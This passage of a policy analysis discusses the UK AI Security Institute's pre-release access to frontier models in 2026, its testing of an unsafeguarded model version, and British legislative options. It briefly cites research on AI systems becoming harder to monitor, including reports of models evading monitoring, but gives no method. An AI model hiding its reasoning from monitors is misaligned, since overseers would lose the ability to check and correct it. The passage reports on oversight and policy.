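Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, raised a different security problem. He told the Guardian, as Butcher relays it, that the AI companies could not prevent "an adversarial country from stealing the models". If Irving is right, a spy has less need to go through AISI, and delaying the institute's access does little to protect the models. Narayan was preparing to demand in his speech on 12 October that the leading companies strengthen their security and not be left to regulate themselves. The speech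 therefore put pressure on companies whose cooperation Britain had just regained.

### Mythos 5.2 and the other new models

The best evidence of renewed access comes from AISI's own work. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-deployment testing. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes measurements that AISI had made during such testing since May. That period includes the months before the request, so the general description does not prove that access resumed in October.

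The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. AISI could have tested that version after the launch, but the article also refers to a test of the model before its launch, so AISI almost certainly had it before 9 November.

The article mentions another model, which AISI calls DERWENT and describes as the newest it had tested. AISI did not disclose whether the model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or another company. The code name may mean that the developer had not yet announced the model, in which case AISI was still receiving unreleased models after Mythos 5.2.

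The table compares AISI's access to Mythos 5.2 with its access at earlier launches in 2026.

| Model | Launch | Time AISI had before launch | What AISI is known to have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | "Brief" | The model with its safeguards, which AISI attacked |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Not known | A version without hacking filters, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None | Nothing before launch |
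| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | "Limited" for part of the work | A pre-release version, in about 1,000 simulated runs |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not known | A pre-release version with safeguards off |

AISI's access to Mythos 5.2 looks as deep as any it had received from Anthropic that year, because the safeguards were off. How long the access lasted is harder to judge. If Anthropic waited for the reversal before supplying the model, AISI had at most four working weeks with it before launch, and possibly much less. Four weeks would be twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could also have supplied an early version before the Telegraph's story appeared, since the administration presumably decided some time before the newspaper learned of it.

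Customer access also seems to have widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes. The invitation does not mention nationality, whereas the September announcement confined Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. Washington may have relaxed its view of foreign access in general, and AISI may have benefited from that change.

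In November, shortly before its share listing, Anthropic gave AISI an unprotected model, even though the institute's last tests of a Mythos model had produced very bad publicity. A company trying to avoid embarrassing results would more likely have kept AISI waiting, so the White House request looks like a large part of the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September. It may not be the whole reason, because AISI also improved its security between the two launches. Any worry Anthropic had about how the institute ran its tests would have eased at almost the same time as the pressure from Washington.

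It is less clear what OpenAI did after the reversal. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra is the obvious place to check for a summary of AISI's results, since its predecessor's card included one. The reversal allowed OpenAI to submit the new model but did not require it to, so Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 is not evidence of what OpenAI did. DERWENT could be an OpenAI model, but that is a guess.

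No one has reported that AISI received Mythos 5.1, though it may have been among the models the Cabinet Office meant on 12 October. By November AISI had a more capable successor to study, so a late copy of Mythos 5.1 would have done little to help it warn anyone. The copy could still have helped AISI follow changes from one model to the next, as Taylor and colleagues set out to do. Without it, AISI has no measurement of Anthropic's most capable models between Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, which makes it harder to tell whether a change between those two was gradual or sudden.

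### British policy since the reversal

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made any new promise to Britain about testing. Both could still withhold a model, as they could before September, and the White House could repeat its request.

In his speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. AISI has the opposite problem, because by Narayan's account it employs more than a hundred technical experts, but no law lets them demand access to a model.

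The measures he announced would not change this. According to Butcher, the Telegraph expected amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the requirement for companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. The Cabinet Office was more cautious, saying the government would "explore" strengthening the bill and work out the details with parliamentarians, experts and operators. The government was also considering how organisations could report near misses and how the state should respond to a serious incident caused by AI agents.

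These plans mostly deal with what happens once a model is in use. A hospital or water company might have to report a breach caused by an AI system, but OpenAI would not have to show AISI its next model before releasing it. AISI might learn from incident reports what to test for, but the reports could not replace that early access.

The UK government explained why it wants this access. Two pilots using frontier AI had helped it find and fix more than a thousand possible flaws in its own systems, and it planned to extend them. The White House official had cited much the same work as a reason for the US to go first. Britain also has systems to repair, and it can start sooner if it learns early what a new model can do.

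As of 17 November AISI still had no power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would take legislation. Even then, if the US government again asked or ordered a company to hold a model back, the company would face contradictory demands from two governments. It would probably obey the one that could take its main product off the market. But a legal duty to share would make a US request, as opposed to an order, harder to follow, because complying would mean breaking British law.

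Narayan is also trying to gain influence through technical standards. He told his audience that AISI would play a significant part in shaping them and that AI would be central to Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI published its first suggestions the same day. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes them as technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Such guidance may improve the tests that companies and other governments run, but it does not entitle AISI to run its own.

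Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They point out that safety institutes in other countries and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. They also want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Another body could then certify those firms. Some of this would need a wider mandate from ministers.

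Their advice makes sense as insurance, since AISI can maintain software and write requirements whatever the White House decides. Requirements for critical infrastructure might also give Britain some leverage, because developers selling to those customers would have to let someone check their models. But that check could come after a model's general release, and a certified British firm, like AISI, would need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased version. If AISI moved much of its staff to this work, it would also have fewer people for the tests that led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair their safeguards.
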